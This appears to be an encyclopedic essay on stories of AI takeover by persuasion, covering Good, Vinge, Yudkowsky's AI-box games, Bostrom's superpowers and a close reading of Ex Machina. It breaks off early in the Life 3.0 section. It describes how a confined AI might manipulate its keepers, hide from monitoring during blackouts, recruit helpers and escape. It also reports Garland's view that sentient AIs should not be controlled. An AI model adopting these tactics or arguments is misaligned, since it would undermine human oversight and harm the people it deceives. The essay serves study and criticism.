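# Manipulative AI in popular takeover stories of the 2010s, from Ex Machina to Life 3.0

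## What a takeover by persuasion is, and where the idea came from

A takeover by persuasion is a scenario in which an artificial intelligence gains its freedom, or lasting power over everyone else, by persuading or manipulating people instead of overpowering them. A few mathematicians and AI theorists had sketched the idea by 1970. In the 2010s it reached a mass audience through films such as Alex Garland's *Ex Machina* (2014), television series such as *Westworld*, and popular science books such as *Life 3.0* (2017) by the physicist Max Tegmark. In the better-known robot story, of which *The Terminator* is the standard example, armed machines hunt people down. Eden (2016) complained in *The Singularity Controversy* that this robot uprising had become the public's whole picture of AI danger and crowded out subtler machines like those in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Ex Machina*.

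The persuasion stories share the premise that a machine can act through the people who talk to it, even if it has no body, army or internet connection. It can try to get them to do whatever it cannot do itself. Its makers cannot completely cut off communication without making the machine pointless, because its purpose is to tell them things.

### The terms

*Confinement* means keeping an AI away from networks and machinery, so that it can act on the world only through the people who deal with it. This is usually nicknamed the "AI box". A *keeper*, often called a "gatekeeper" in the literature, is a person who can release a confined AI or act for it outside.

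*Persuasion* is changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, fairly or unfairly. *Manipulation* is influence that exploits a person's weaknesses or bypasses their judgement, with or without false statements. *Deception* is deliberately causing someone to hold a false belief.

Suppose an AI on an isolated computer is trying to get a technician to plug in a network cable. If it shows him honest figures on how much faster its vaccine research would go with outside databases, that is only persuasion. If it waits until the end of his double shift, when he can barely think, and brings up his mother, who died of the disease the vaccine is meant to prevent, that is manipulation, even though every word is true. If it tells him at noon, when he is rested and alert, that the director approved the cable that morning, and she didn't, that is deception, because he is reasoning well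 from a false premise.

A *takeover* happens when an AI, or a small group using one, gains lasting control that others can no longer contest. An AI that escapes its box has not yet taken over, because everybody else in the world can still try to stop it. Sotala (2019), in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, distinguishes a decisive strategic advantage, with which an AI could dominate the world completely, from a major one, which is only enough to threaten catastrophe. Only the decisive kind amounts to a takeover, so causing great harm is not enough.

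*AI Deception* (2023), a survey of cases in which AI systems misled people, divides the ways an AI might gain power over humans into soft and hard. Soft power includes media campaigns, AI-led religions and personalised persuasion, which means fitting a message to what the sender knows about the recipient. Hard power is violence, threats of violence and economic coercion. Deception helps with both, so lying does not distinguish stories of takeover by persuasion from violent ones. A story in which a machine lies to get into a weapons store and then starts shooting belongs with violent takeover stories such as *The Terminator*.

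### Good's condition

Most later writers start from a 1965 passage by the British mathematician I. J. Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a still better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

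A Gizmodo article observes that people who quote the passage often drop the condition. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge kept it in 1993, and so did Tegmark, who has the characters in the opening story of *Life 3.0* act on Good's argument. That story appears in Nautilus as *The Last Invention of Man*. In the two sentences after the passage, reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, Good remarks that people seldom make this point outside science fiction, and that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously.

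Good's condition is odd because it relies on the machine to explain how to restrain it, rather than on locks. Its makers would depend on advice they are not clever enough to check, so they could not tell a docile machine's good advice from the advice of a machine that is not docile.

Good developed this idea himself five years later. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes a 1951 passage in which Alan Turing mentioned that people might keep machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. The timeline of early arguments in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes Good's 1970 reply to that sort of suggestion. Good wrote that the machine could advise its owners on whom to hire as its operators, suggesting generous pay and favouring older men with little fear of dismissal. It could then replace the operators with robots and have its opponents ridiculed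 and, if necessary, imprisoned. The first steps are all staffing advice, which the machine could give without lying or being exceptionally intelligent.

Vinge used the point to argue against confinement. The engineer Eric Drexler had argued that people could hold superhuman machines under rules or physical confinement and safely examine their output. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house, with only limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly. Vinge argued that over some years of your own time, you would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. A minute for the masters would be almost two years for you. The argument is strong because it requires the prisoner only to think faster, not to be cleverer. Its weakness is that even a prisoner with centuries to think learns about the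 people outside only as fast as they reply.

Earlier fiction contained parts of this idea. HAL, the ship's computer in *2001* (1968), lies to the crew but kills through the machinery it already controls, whereas Wintermute, in William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984), has to recruit a team of people to break the restraints on it. Muehlhauser's timeline also includes Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P1* (1977), in which a self-improving program fakes its own death so it can grow in secret.

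### The AI-box games

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of advanced AI, turned a dispute over whether an AI could be confined into a game. People kept suggesting to him that an AI could be kept in sealed hardware with a single channel to its programmers. He kept answering that an AI smarter than humans would persuade them to let it out, and they said they could always refuse. So, as he recounts on his page about the games, he offered to play the AI while a doubter played the keeper, in a private chat of at least two hours. Yudkowsky would pay the keeper if the keeper had not released the AI by the end.

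After two games he wrote down a fuller set of rules, and he says he had already followed their limits on the AI player. The AI player may promise anything within the fiction but may not offer anything real, such as a bribe. A release counts only if it is deliberate and voluntary, so tricking the keeper into typing the words does not count. The keeper may resist with good or bad arguments, refuse outright or drop out of character, as long as he keeps talking until the time is up. Neither player may reveal what they said unless both agree.

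Nathan Russell played the keeper in March 2002, with $10 at stake, and David McFadzean in July 2002, with $20. Both let the AI out. Yudkowsky's later essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* reports three more games, played after people began offering stakes in the thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the next two and then stopped, with a total of three wins and two losses. He has published no transcripts. He explained in advance that he did not want onlookers to read a winning conversation and conclude that it would never have worked on them.

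Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which seems right, since there were only five games, with one persuader and a handful of volunteers. The secrecy rule makes the results harder to dismiss, but it also stops anyone from checking whether the winning conversations would have moved a person who was guarding something real. The keepers knew they were not talking to a real AI, so by letting it out they lost only some pride and the stake, which was $10 or $20 in the first two games and far more in the later ones. On the other hand, they had no practical reason to give in, and their opponent was a human, not the superior mind that the argument is about.

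Yudkowsky's record also got worse as the money grew, from two wins out of two to one out of three. Higher stakes may make a keeper more determined to resist. But the early opponents also sincerely held that nothing could persuade them, while the later ones struck Yudkowsky as merely curious. Five games are too few to tell which difference mattered. The games do show that people can misjudge whether they can be persuaded, since two keepers said beforehand that they could not imagine any words that would make them open the box, and both opened it.

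The question in the games is also narrower than the one in the stories. The rules assume a single keeper with both the power and the right to release the AI. Yudkowsky deliberately left out committees, keepers who accept a dangerous blueprint as a gift, and night janitors with phones, all of which novelists and screenwriters can use.

On his page, Yudkowsky describes the claim he was defending as the belief that a mind both faster and better than ours could probably take over a human mind through a text-only terminal. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) repeats that sentence almost word for word.

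### Social manipulation as a "superpower"

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its most systematic form in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book that reached well beyond the specialists. He asked what an AI would have to be good at in order to take over the world, and named six "superpowers": intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Social manipulation covers modelling people psychologically, manipulating them and persuading them by rhetoric. His table gives it these uses:

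- recruiting human support, and with it resources that the AI lacks;
- persuading the keepers of a confined AI to let it out;
- persuading states and organisations to adopt some course of action.

An AI might use persuasion to recruit a helper, win its release or sway a state. These tasks are useful for comparing the stories because they differ so much in difficulty. Recruiting a helper can be easy. Bostrom retells a scenario of Yudkowsky's in which an AI with internet access needs just one person whom it can pay, blackmail or fool into following simple instructions, and he points out that swindlers find such people every day. Human-level skill is enough, since the AI can try thousands of strangers. Winning release is harder because the AI has to persuade particular people, who have presumably been warned. Swaying a state means persuading many people at once, over months or years, while rivals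 and journalists watch.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives examples of that last use. An AI might offer a dictator technological or political advantages in return for help, or try to influence elections through social media. The paper also notes that some people are hard to persuade, and that every failed attempt may reveal part of the plan. An AI might lower that risk by building trust long before it asks for anything, or by using only small nudges.

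Bostrom thought an AI would rely on persuasion for only part of a takeover. His sequence has four phases: people build an early AI, it improves itself, it prepares in secret, and it acts in the open. Persuasion belongs mostly to the secret phase, in which the AI hides its abilities, gets an internet connection and finds humans to do physical work for it. After that it builds its own machinery. Bostrom thought an AI might instead hijack politics or bias the flow of information, but that this might be needlessly slow. Tegmark's opening story, built around a media company, relies on this route.

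Bostrom also considered how to make an AI's keepers harder to persuade. One precaution is to let the AI communicate only through a slow text link, which rules out emotive sounds and images, though he expected this to help only slightly. A stricter one is to let it answer only yes or no. In *Ex Machina*, by contrast, the confined machine has a face and a voice, and people can see it through a glass wall.

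The table sets out what the ability would be good for, but it is not evidence that any machine will have it. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, explains that Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. *Superhuman persuasion*, in the ordinary sense, only requires changing minds or conduct more reliably than the best human persuaders could in the same position. An AI could do that and still be far from outmatching every government, newspaper and advertising agency combined.

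The guide also quotes an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom compares a supercomputer's relation to a human with a human's relation to a mouse. Davis asked what follows if the better comparison is an elephant and a mouse, since an elephant has a much bigger brain but does not control mice.

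### The works, by date

*Our Final Invention*, *Superintelligence* and *Life 3.0* are non-fiction books that contain invented scenarios. The rest are fiction throughout.

- **2011:** *Avogadro Corp*, novel by William Hertling. An email program rewrites people's messages to protect its own project.
- **2011–2016:** *Person of Interest*, television series. Two rival surveillance AIs act through human agents.
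- **2013:** *Her*, film by Spike Jonze. A man falls in love with his operating system; nobody takes over anything.
- **2013:** *Our Final Invention*, book by James Barrat. It opens with a confined AI that wants to get out.
- **2014:** *Superintelligence*, book by Nick Bostrom. It contains the six superpowers and the four-phase takeover.
- **2014:** *Ex Machina*, film by Alex Garland. A confined robot works on the young programmer who has come to test it.
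- **2016–2022:** *Westworld*, television series. An android in a theme park gets technicians to alter its mind.
- **2017:** *Life 3.0*, book by Max Tegmark. A small team uses a confined AI to build a media empire.
- **2018:** *Upgrade*, film by Leigh Whannell. A chip in a paralysed man's spine offers him help and revenge.
- **2019:** *I Am Mother*, film by Grant Sputore. A robot raises a girl in a bunker and controls what she knows of the world outside.

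## How Ava escapes in Ex Machina, and whether she is a villain

*Ex Machina* takes place almost entirely in the house of Nathan Bateman, founder of Blue Book, the world's dominant search engine. Caleb Smith, a 26-year-old programmer at the company, wins a staff lottery to spend a week there with him. Nathan has Caleb sign a non-disclosure agreement, reveals that he has built an artificial intelligence, and asks him to judge whether it is conscious. The machine, Ava, has a woman's face, hands and feet on a body of visible mesh and machinery. Nathan keeps her behind thick glass in a few underground rooms, and before Caleb arrives she has talked only to Nathan.

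Caleb soon objects that this is not a Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine he cannot see, and tries to tell which is which. Nathan replies that Ava would pass that easily, and that the real test is to show Caleb that she is a robot and find out whether he still feels she has consciousness. Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics who advised on the film, liked this line so much that he named the idea the "Garland test" after the writer and director, as he explains in Y Combinator's *Ex Machina's Scientific Advisor* (2017). Within the story, however, Nathan is hiding his real aim, which is to find out whether Ava can get Caleb to help her escape.

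### The sessions

The film numbers Caleb's meetings with Ava as sessions, and Scraps from the Loft's *Ex Machina (2014)* has the dialogue of all seven. In the first, Ava only answers his ice-breaking questions, gives her age as "one" without specifying a unit, and asks whether he will come back tomorrow.

Caleb leaves enchanted. Over a beer he starts guessing at how Ava's language system works, but Nathan cuts him off because he only wants to hear how Caleb feels about her. The next morning Caleb worries that testing Ava by conversation is like testing a chess computer by playing chess, which shows whether it makes good moves but not whether it knows what chess is. Nathan tells him to drop the textbook approach and asks how Ava feels about Caleb. Caleb's employer has now twice steered him away from analyzing Ava and towards talking about feelings, before she has tried to manipulate him.

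Ava makes her first move in their second session. She asks whether Caleb wants to be her friend, then points out that they can hardly be friends while he studies her and she learns nothing about him. The point is fair, and he agrees to talk about himself. Within minutes she knows that he is single, has no brothers or sisters, lost both parents in a car crash at 15, and took up coding during nearly a year in hospital. She also gets him to call Nathan a friend, and then to hedge about whether Nathan is a good friend.

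At that moment the power fails and the cameras shut off. Ava tells Caleb that Nathan isn't his friend and that he shouldn't trust anything Nathan says. When the lights return, she is halfway through an innocent sentence about books they might discuss, and she asks Caleb if that is okay. He goes along with it. At dinner Nathan asks what happened during the blackout, which he couldn't see, and Caleb says that nothing did. The lie is small but awkward to take back, and Caleb is now hiding something from the man he is supposed to report to.

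In session three, Ava tells Caleb that she has never been outside. If she could go anywhere, she would go to a busy traffic intersection to watch people, and she suggests they could go together. "It's a date," Caleb says. She has him close his eyes while she puts on clothes that hide most of her machinery, then tells him this is what she would wear on their date.

After treating Caleb's joke as an invitation, Ava asks whether he is attracted to her, then tells him that he seems to be. She can tell from his micro-expressions, the tiny movements that betray a feeling, and from the way his eyes fix on her lips. She adds that she hopes he is watching her on the cameras at night, which he can do from the screen in his bedroom. Ava has learned that he is attracted to her and embarrassed by it. By saying so aloud and welcoming it, she has also turned his private lapse into something they share.

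Caleb then sensibly asks Nathan whether he gave Ava sexuality as a diversion, like a stage magician with a hot assistant, and whether he programmed her to flirt with him. Nathan says he programmed her to be heterosexual, just as nature or nurture programmed Caleb, and assures him that Ava isn't pretending to like him. Caleb has guessed the trick by the third day, but Nathan talks him out of it.

In session four, Caleb tells Ava that he is there to find out whether she is conscious or only simulating it. She says this makes her sad. During the next blackout, he suggests that Nathan may be staging the power cuts to see how they behave when they think nobody is watching. Ava admits that she causes the cuts herself by reversing the current through the plates that charge her batteries. Caleb could end their privacy by telling Nathan, but he says nothing, and the shared secret ties him more closely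 to her.

Caleb tells Nathan that he can't have been chosen by lottery. Nathan admits this but tells a more flattering lie, that he searched for the most talented coder in the company. Later, Caleb watches on his bedroom screen, without sound, as Nathan tears up one of Ava's drawings.

In session five Ava tests Caleb and warns him that she will know if he lies. She begins with his favourite colour and his earliest memory, and both times she catches him in a careless answer and gets a better one. By the time she asks whether he is a good person, he has accepted her as a judge of his honesty. He tries to stop the game, but she won't let him, and he says he thinks he is one. She then asks what will happen to her if she fails his test. He says it isn't up to him. She asks why it is up to anyone, and whether there are people who might switch him off. Then the power goes out, and she tells him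 she wants to be with him and asks if he wants to be with her.

The order of Ava's questions matters because Caleb has just called himself good when he has to decide what a good person does about a prisoner who may be about to die. Ava has learned that he cares about being decent and that he has no authority to protect her, so he can only help her behind Nathan's back.

Caleb learns the rest from Nathan, who says he will build another model after Ava and that reworking her mind will erase her memories. Caleb refills Nathan's glass until he passes out, takes his keycard and gets into his computer. He alters the security program and finds recordings of earlier android women, one of whom keeps asking why Nathan won't let her out. Kyoko, Nathan's silent housekeeper, peels back her skin to show that she is an android too. Caleb is so shaken that he cuts open his arm that night to check whether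 he is human.

Ava doesn't beg Caleb to help her until session six, during another blackout. He agrees, and tells her that he will get Nathan drunk that night, steal his card and reprogram the doors, and that she must cut the power at ten o'clock. Her plea doesn't change the outcome, because he did all of his part the night before. He gives her a false timetable because he rightly suspects that Nathan is listening.

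Most of what Ava tells Caleb is true. Nathan is lying to him, is holding her prisoner, and plans to erase her. She manipulates Caleb by playing on his loneliness and his attraction to her. If she also deceives him, it is about her feelings and whether they will leave together. But even someone who felt nothing for Ava might have opened the doors after hearing what Nathan does with old models. Caleb's false hope is most harmful to his own safety, because he makes no plan for the possibility that she will leave without him.

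### What Nathan rigged

On the last day, Nathan tells Caleb that Ava was "a rat in a maze" and that he gave her one way out, which was Caleb. To take it, she would need self-awareness, imagination, manipulation, sexuality and empathy. Nathan had chosen Caleb based on Caleb's search history, which showed a good kid with a moral compass. Caleb adds that he also had no family and no girlfriend. When he asks whether Nathan designed Ava's face from his pornography profile, Nathan groans and says that a search engine has to be good for something.

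Nathan chose Caleb for the same facts that Ava draws out so skillfully in session two. He also tore up her drawing on purpose, to give her proof of his cruelty to show Caleb and to hide that he was planting a battery-powered camera that would keep running through the blackouts. Garland's screenplay, which Hugging Face hosts, differs from the film in places. In it, the drawing is a portrait of Caleb, and Nathan is watching a monitor as Ava rests her hand on a charging plate just before a blackout. He then writes himself a note, so he may well have known who was cutting the power.

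In *Old Answers to New Questions*, a review for psychologists, Roess (2016) shows why the choice of Caleb matters so much. He compares the set-up to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. In experiments, encouraging empathy led only some players to act against their own interests for the other's sake, so Nathan had to find someone who would. Roess adds that people who worry about privacy tend to think of secrets that their data might expose, and less about what harmless searches reveal of their character, which may be far more useful to a manipulator.

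Nathan also controls the conditions of Caleb's stay. Caleb sleeps in a room without windows, can't use the phone, and for a week has nobody to consult except Nathan and Ava, who are both manipulating him. In a review for Strange Horizons, Acks describes the two as playing chess against each other with Caleb as the pawn, and finds Nathan much the cruder player. Nathan tells Caleb what Caleb is thinking and overrides him when he disagrees.

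Some of the success is due to Ava's own skill. She reads faces extremely well, times the blackouts for moments when Caleb is wavering, and gradually takes over an examination that was supposed to be of her. SF Encyclopedia's *Ex Machina* notes that she reads Caleb's face while he tests hers, and does the better job. Apart from the near-perfect lie detection, though, a gifted human con artist could do all of this, and nothing in the film requires superhuman persuasion.

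Nathan's test can't answer the question either. Its only subject is Caleb, whom Nathan chose because he was likely to say yes, and it has no comparison group. It doesn't show whether a clumsier machine would have won Caleb over, or whether Ava could have persuaded a married engineer with a low opinion of robots. The closest comparison is Kyoko. Charles Rubin observes in *The New Atlantis*' "Mind Games" that she convinces Caleb she is a human woman without speaking. Rubin also asks why Nathan invented a harder test than Turing's and then had to cheat so that Ava could pass it.

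Nathan calls the result proof of "true AI". It is good evidence that Ava can model another mind and plan around it, but it doesn't show whether she feels anything. Caleb raised that question with his example of the chess computer, and it is still unresolved on the last day, when Nathan asks him whether they ever got past it. Ava might like Caleb or be unable to like anyone, but Nathan then offers a third possibility, that she may be pretending to like him because she sees him as a means of escape.

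### The doors, the knife and the helicopter

Nathan designed his doors to lock when the power fails, since otherwise anyone could open them by cutting the electricity. Ava can cut the power whenever she likes, but this only keeps her locked in. Caleb reprograms the doors to open when the power fails, so the escape depends on both his change and Ava's ability to cut the power.

On the last evening Nathan refuses to drink, confronts Caleb with the recording of his plan, and believes that he has won. The power fails at ten, as scheduled. Nathan, relaxed, asks what the new program would have done. Caleb explains, then reveals that he installed it the day before. A moment later the monitors come back on and show that Ava is out of her room. The cleverest deception in the escape is therefore a human's. Nathan underestimated Caleb, whom he had just called a "pretty good" programmer, even though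 he had heard the plan in detail and read Caleb's search history.

Ava gets as far as the corridor through persuasion. Nathan knocks Caleb out, arms himself with a metal bar and orders her back to her room. She asks whether he will ever let her out if she obeys. He says yes, and she charges at him. Rubin thinks she has seen in his face that he is lying, and the screenplay supports this reading by calling for a close-up of Nathan's micro-expressions at that point. But Nathan is stronger. He smashes her forearm and is dragging her back when Kyoko stabs him from behind with a kitchen knife. He strikes Kyoko down, and Ava finishes killing him. Without Kyoko, Nathan would probably have locked Ava up again or destroyed her.

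Kyoko's motive is less clear. Nathan claims she understands no English, and in the screenplay he has removed her higher functions. But she visits Ava's room beforehand, and the two stand close together in the corridor just before the fight. In the Hugging Face text, Kyoko's lips are open but don't move, and the only sound is static with pulses in it. Rubin concludes that the two machines had made their own plan within Caleb's, which would mean Ava had a second helper neither man knew about.

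Ava also has to persuade the helicopter pilot. She repairs herself with an arm and skin from the older androids, puts on a dress, takes Nathan's card and walks out to meet the flight that is supposed to take Caleb home. The pilot expects the young man he dropped off a week earlier, but leaves with a woman he has never seen. Shanahan has wondered what she says to him. The audience never hears that conversation or whatever passes between Ava and Kyoko, although these two exchanges, for which Nathan had prepared nothing, are among the most important acts of persuasion in a film about persuasion.

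Ava ends up at a crowded city crossing, much like the one she described to Caleb, and disappears among the people. Her escape is far short of a takeover, and she never mentions wanting power over anyone. Nathan is the one who predicts that AIs will one day look back on humans as we look at fossil skeletons. Some critics take the ending as the start of that future. The SF Encyclopedia entry calls Ava a "successor entity" and describes her success as ominous for *Homo sapiens*. That is a reasonable guess about what happens after the last scene, but the film doesn't show it.

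### Fooled examiner or freed prisoner

On one reading, *Ex Machina* is about an examiner who fails. Caleb is supposed to assess Ava, but when she feigns affection, he tries to rescue her instead. As a result, Nathan dies and Ava leaves Caleb shouting behind a locked door in a house that nobody visits. Rubin thinks he will probably starve. According to the SF Encyclopedia, Ava has to "dupe the infatuated Caleb" to get out. Roess sees her as amoral and blames the test. He argues that if a machine can pass a test only through deceit and manipulation, any machine that passes will be a deceiver and manipulator. Nathan used Ava and Caleb as instruments, and he selected for a machine that would also use people that way.

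In AI Podcast Clips' *Ava's Smile*, Garland says he saw Ava as a conscious being, different from himself, whom humans had imprisoned and who made value judgements about how to get out. He says many people instead took the film for the story of an evil robot without empathy who murders two men. Asked whether Ava is good or evil, he says she is good, and that HAL in *2001* is neutral.

Garland told Motherboard that Ava is the protagonist and that he deliberately led viewers to think it was Caleb. Caleb's task is to understand what is happening in Ava's head, but at some point he stops trying and thinks only about himself in relation to her. Garland wants viewers to ask why. On this view, Caleb's mistake was to lose interest in Ava except as a woman who might love him.

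When the interviewer in Scientific American's *The Inner Lives of Robots* suggested the film was a warning that we won't be able to control AIs, Garland replied that we shouldn't be trying to, because a sentient AI would have rights. He mentioned an open letter from a meeting of AI scientists in Puerto Rico in January 2015, which he understood as a promise to make sure that AIs do what we want. He was content with that only if the AIs were not self-aware.

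Caleb is a problem for his reading. A prisoner may have a right to kill the jailer who is about to destroy her, but Caleb had risked a lot to free Ava and was no threat when she abandoned him. Roess thinks the abandonment isn't even believable. In simulations of the prisoner's dilemma where players meet repeatedly, the winners generally cooperate, punish betrayal and then forgive. He argues that a machine as capable as Ava would surely keep its only ally.

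This objection is weaker than it looks, because the result he relies on concerns players who expect to meet again, and Ava may have no intention of seeing Caleb again. Caleb is also the only living person who knows both what she is and what she did, so leaving him behind is cruel but not stupid. Rubin judges her conduct inhumane yet "not exactly inhuman", since people have faked love, betrayed allies and killed captors to get out of prison. But he also asks whether Ava would have seemed any less human if she had acted grateful.

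Garland also told Motherboard that Ava may seem to have no empathy for the men, but that the machines have empathy for each other. The ending only partly supports this. Kyoko dies helping Ava, who glances at her briefly while leaving. In the screenplay, Jade, one of the older androids, can still move and turns her head to look while Ava takes her skin. Ava looks back at her, carries on, and closes the cabinet door.

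Garland has suggested that captivity damaged Ava. When an interviewer asked what sort of world she would create as President of the United States, he compared her to a teenager who has stabbed somebody after a terrible childhood. Knowing the teenager's history, you would judge him less harshly but still be wary of making him president. Garland said that Ava isn't bad by nature, but that she came into the world as a prisoner of humans.

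The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because they answer different questions. What Nathan owed Ava depends on whether she has a mind that can suffer. Caleb's competence as an examiner depends on whether he understood what she would do once she was free, and he plainly didn't. Ava could be a conscious prisoner with every right to leave and still lie to the person who could free her, and Caleb would have been fooled in the same way if she were not conscious.

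Viewers have trouble deciding whether Ava is a villain partly because Garland made it difficult on purpose. Films usually let the audience see that a character is lying even when the other characters can't. In Lightspeed's *Alex Garland*, he says he talked to the actors before shooting about avoiding this, so the characters often deceive the audience and each other at the same time. The viewer therefore judges Ava on much the same evidence as Caleb does until she walks past his door.

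### The smile and the missing shot

Just before she leaves the building, Ava looks over her shoulder and smiles. Everything she has done until then could be a performance for an examiner, but now she has no one to convince, and she smiles for herself. Garland told AI Podcast Clips that this was the best indication of an inner state anyone could have, and that it slightly bugged him that nobody had ever noticed. He suspected some people saw an evil smile, a gloat at having fooled the men.

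Shanahan told Y Combinator that he saw an early version of the film and advised Garland to remove Ava's smile because he found it too human. Garland thought the smile was important and kept it.

The finished film leaves out a shot that shows how differently Ava perceives people. In the Hugging Face screenplay, when the pilot walks up to Ava, the camera takes her point of view. Facial-recognition vectors flutter around his face, and when he speaks we hear low pulses of noise instead of words. According to the directions, this is how Ava sees and hears us, and it feels "completely alien". Shanahan saw a rough version in an early cut. He thinks the film-makers dropped it because it didn't work very well on screen, though he isn't certain.

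Shanahan still regards the direction as very significant. He thinks the shot would have led viewers to see Ava as a very strange creature, though perhaps one that could suffer. Without it, he thinks, they lean towards seeing her as conscious in a straightforward way. The film also adds a human gesture that isn't in the screenplay, her smile as she leaves. Both the added smile and the loss of the shot showing her alien way of seeing favour Garland's reading. Shanahan prefers to leave open whether she is conscious like us, conscious in some alien way, or not conscious at all.

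The smile is fairly strong evidence about Ava because Garland invented her and put it there to tell us something. It would be a poor test for real machines, since a robot might smile from habit, or because its makers built it to, whether or not anyone was in the room. Garland makes a related point in the same interview, where he calls people "empathy machines" who are bad judges of consciousness because they are so quick to project it onto things, even a misbehaving computer.

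Garland also seems less troubled than Caleb by the gap between the real and the simulated. When Britt asked him in *Ex Machina Writer/Director Alex Garland Talks Robots, Consciousness and Jackson Pollock* whether it will matter if robots become indistinguishable from humans, he leaned towards no.

### The seductive robot

Ava belongs to a long line of beautiful artificial women, and critics have asked whether the film examines that tradition or just adds to it. Acks, in Strange Horizons, points out that the film fails the Bechdel test, which requires two women to talk to each other about something other than a man. Ava and Kyoko appear to speak only once, probably about Nathan. Acks also finds Nathan's power over Ava more disturbing because he designed her as a woman. He chose every detail of her body, made her physically delicate and heterosexual, and gave her the capacity to enjoy sex.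 He also has sex with Kyoko, who may not be able to consent. Acks sees plenty here for a feminist critic to say about abusive relationships and the commodification of women's bodies.

The same review praises Ava as a complex and thoughtfully written character, though she has less screen time than her captor or her pawn, and says that the ending belongs entirely to her. The essay accompanying the Scraps from the Loft transcript goes further in the film's defence, arguing that it reverses the damsel-in-distress role because Ava starts as an object for men to look at and then frees herself. Nathan's cabinets of discarded women recall Bluebeard, the fairy-tale husband who keeps his murdered wives in a locked room, and readers don't take that story as praise of him.

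Caleb also raises the objection in the film, telling Nathan that an AI doesn't need a gender and that Ava could have been a grey box. Nathan asks why one grey box would ever interact with another, and adds that sexuality is fun. When Motherboard asked Garland about gender, he said it was one of a whole spectrum of concerns in the film and moved on to the machine being the protagonist, which doesn't really answer the question.

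The screenplay gives some support to both sides. When the camera dwells on Ava's body on the bedroom screen, the directions specify that these images are Caleb's point of view, so the leering is his, and the trap works by exploiting it. But when the power fails during his second meeting with her, the directions describe her skin glowing in the dark so that "we" now see the lines of a naked female body, which makes the look the audience's.

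The defence also works much better for Ava than for Kyoko. Kyoko never says an intelligible word, spends much of the screenplay naked or serving food, makes the escape possible, and dies. If the film is about a woman freeing herself from a man's design, Kyoko gets very little of that freedom.

The criticism also affects how far the story applies to other machines. Ava persuades with a face, a voice, a dress and a body that Nathan shaped to one man's taste. The text-only link that Bostrom recommended would have removed nearly all of that. She would still have had her questions about friendship and goodness and her fear of being switched off, but the film does not show how persuasive those alone would have been.

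### Where the film came from

Garland traces the film to an argument with a friend interested in neuroscience, who held, like the physicist Roger Penrose, that something about consciousness rules out a sentient machine. Garland instinctively disliked the idea and, as he told Scientific American, started reading about AI to keep up with his friend. He came across Shanahan's *Embodiment and the Inner Life* (2010), which tries to explain consciousness in purely physical terms and to pursue that explanation until it reaches a limit, if there is one. He had the idea for the film while working through such arguments. He told Bollen, in *Alex Garland*, that he wanted to write about humanlike consciousness in a machine partly because he would inevitably be talking about people too.

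Garland wrote the first draft around 2011, while preparing another film, *Dredd*. He later rewrote much of it, changing the two male characters completely but leaving the robot the same. Then he emailed Shanahan out of the blue. By Shanahan's account, the script was already about 95% finished when he first read it, and he corrected only a few small phrases. Shanahan thinks his main contribution was having written his book, and he hopes the film took one idea from it, which he had drawn from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. The idea is that we find ourselves treating other people as conscious without first examining their behaviour and concluding that they are. Caleb comes to treat Ava this way, without ever reasoning his way to a verdict on her.

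The film also contains a reference to the book, which viewers can find by pausing on the screen where Caleb is reprogramming the doors. Garland let Shanahan fill one window on that screen, and Shanahan wrote a short program that prints the book's ISBN.

Garland wrote the speech behind the "Garland test", whose idea Shanahan admires as a philosophical point, to fix a mistake in the script. Garland recalls that one of the people who checked the script pointed out that a Turing test needs blind controls, so he wrote lines in which Nathan says that they are past that stage.

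In the film, Nathan taught Ava facial expressions by secretly switching on the world's phone cameras. The film was already in production when Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed the scale of American electronic spying in 2013, so his disclosures didn't inspire the surveillance plot, despite the resemblance. They did make Garland's script more believable. Before the disclosures, one person involved in the financing had doubted that audiences would believe a phone could gather such data. Garland was amazed that anyone could accept a walking, talking robot but balk at the phone.

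The film resembles the AI-box argument closely enough that a connection seems likely. As in Yudkowsky's games, a confined machine talks to a person on the other side of a barrier until he lets it out. But there is no direct evidence that Garland had the games in mind. In the podcast interview he speaks of Ava working out how to "get out of that box", but he may just mean the glass box she lives in. He also describes HAL as "a version of the paperclip", a reference to the thought experiment about a machine that destroys everything to pursue a trivial goal. That suggests he knew some of the AI-safety literature by the time of the interview, but that was years after the film came out.

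When Garland and Shanahan explain where the film came from, they mention the philosophy of consciousness but not the games. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* can't have been a source, because it appeared in 2014, after the film had gone into production. Garland could have read Vinge or Yudkowsky, whose arguments had been public for years. He could just as easily have thought of the set-up himself, since most of the plot follows from locking up a talking machine and giving it a visitor.

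## The media company and the breakout in Life 3.0

Ava in *Ex Machina* needs to persuade only one man, and perhaps a helicopter pilot. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) imagines worldwide persuasion in two versions of a story that ends with a single power governing the Earth. In the prelude, a small team uses a confined AI to take over the world. In the fourth chapter, the AI escapes and takes over without them. The two versions are about different dangers, though reviewers sometimes confuse them.

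### A weekend's work

The Omega Team is a research group inside a company that sells ordinary AI products. They are about to build an AI with general abilities, though most of their colleagues see them as likeable dreamers, decades away from their goal. The company's chief executive has picked them for idealism as well as talent. He warns them that a powerful government would do almost anything, including kidnapping, to stop them or steal their code. They go ahead because, like many of the physicists who joined the Manhattan Project, they believe someone worse will get there first if they don't.

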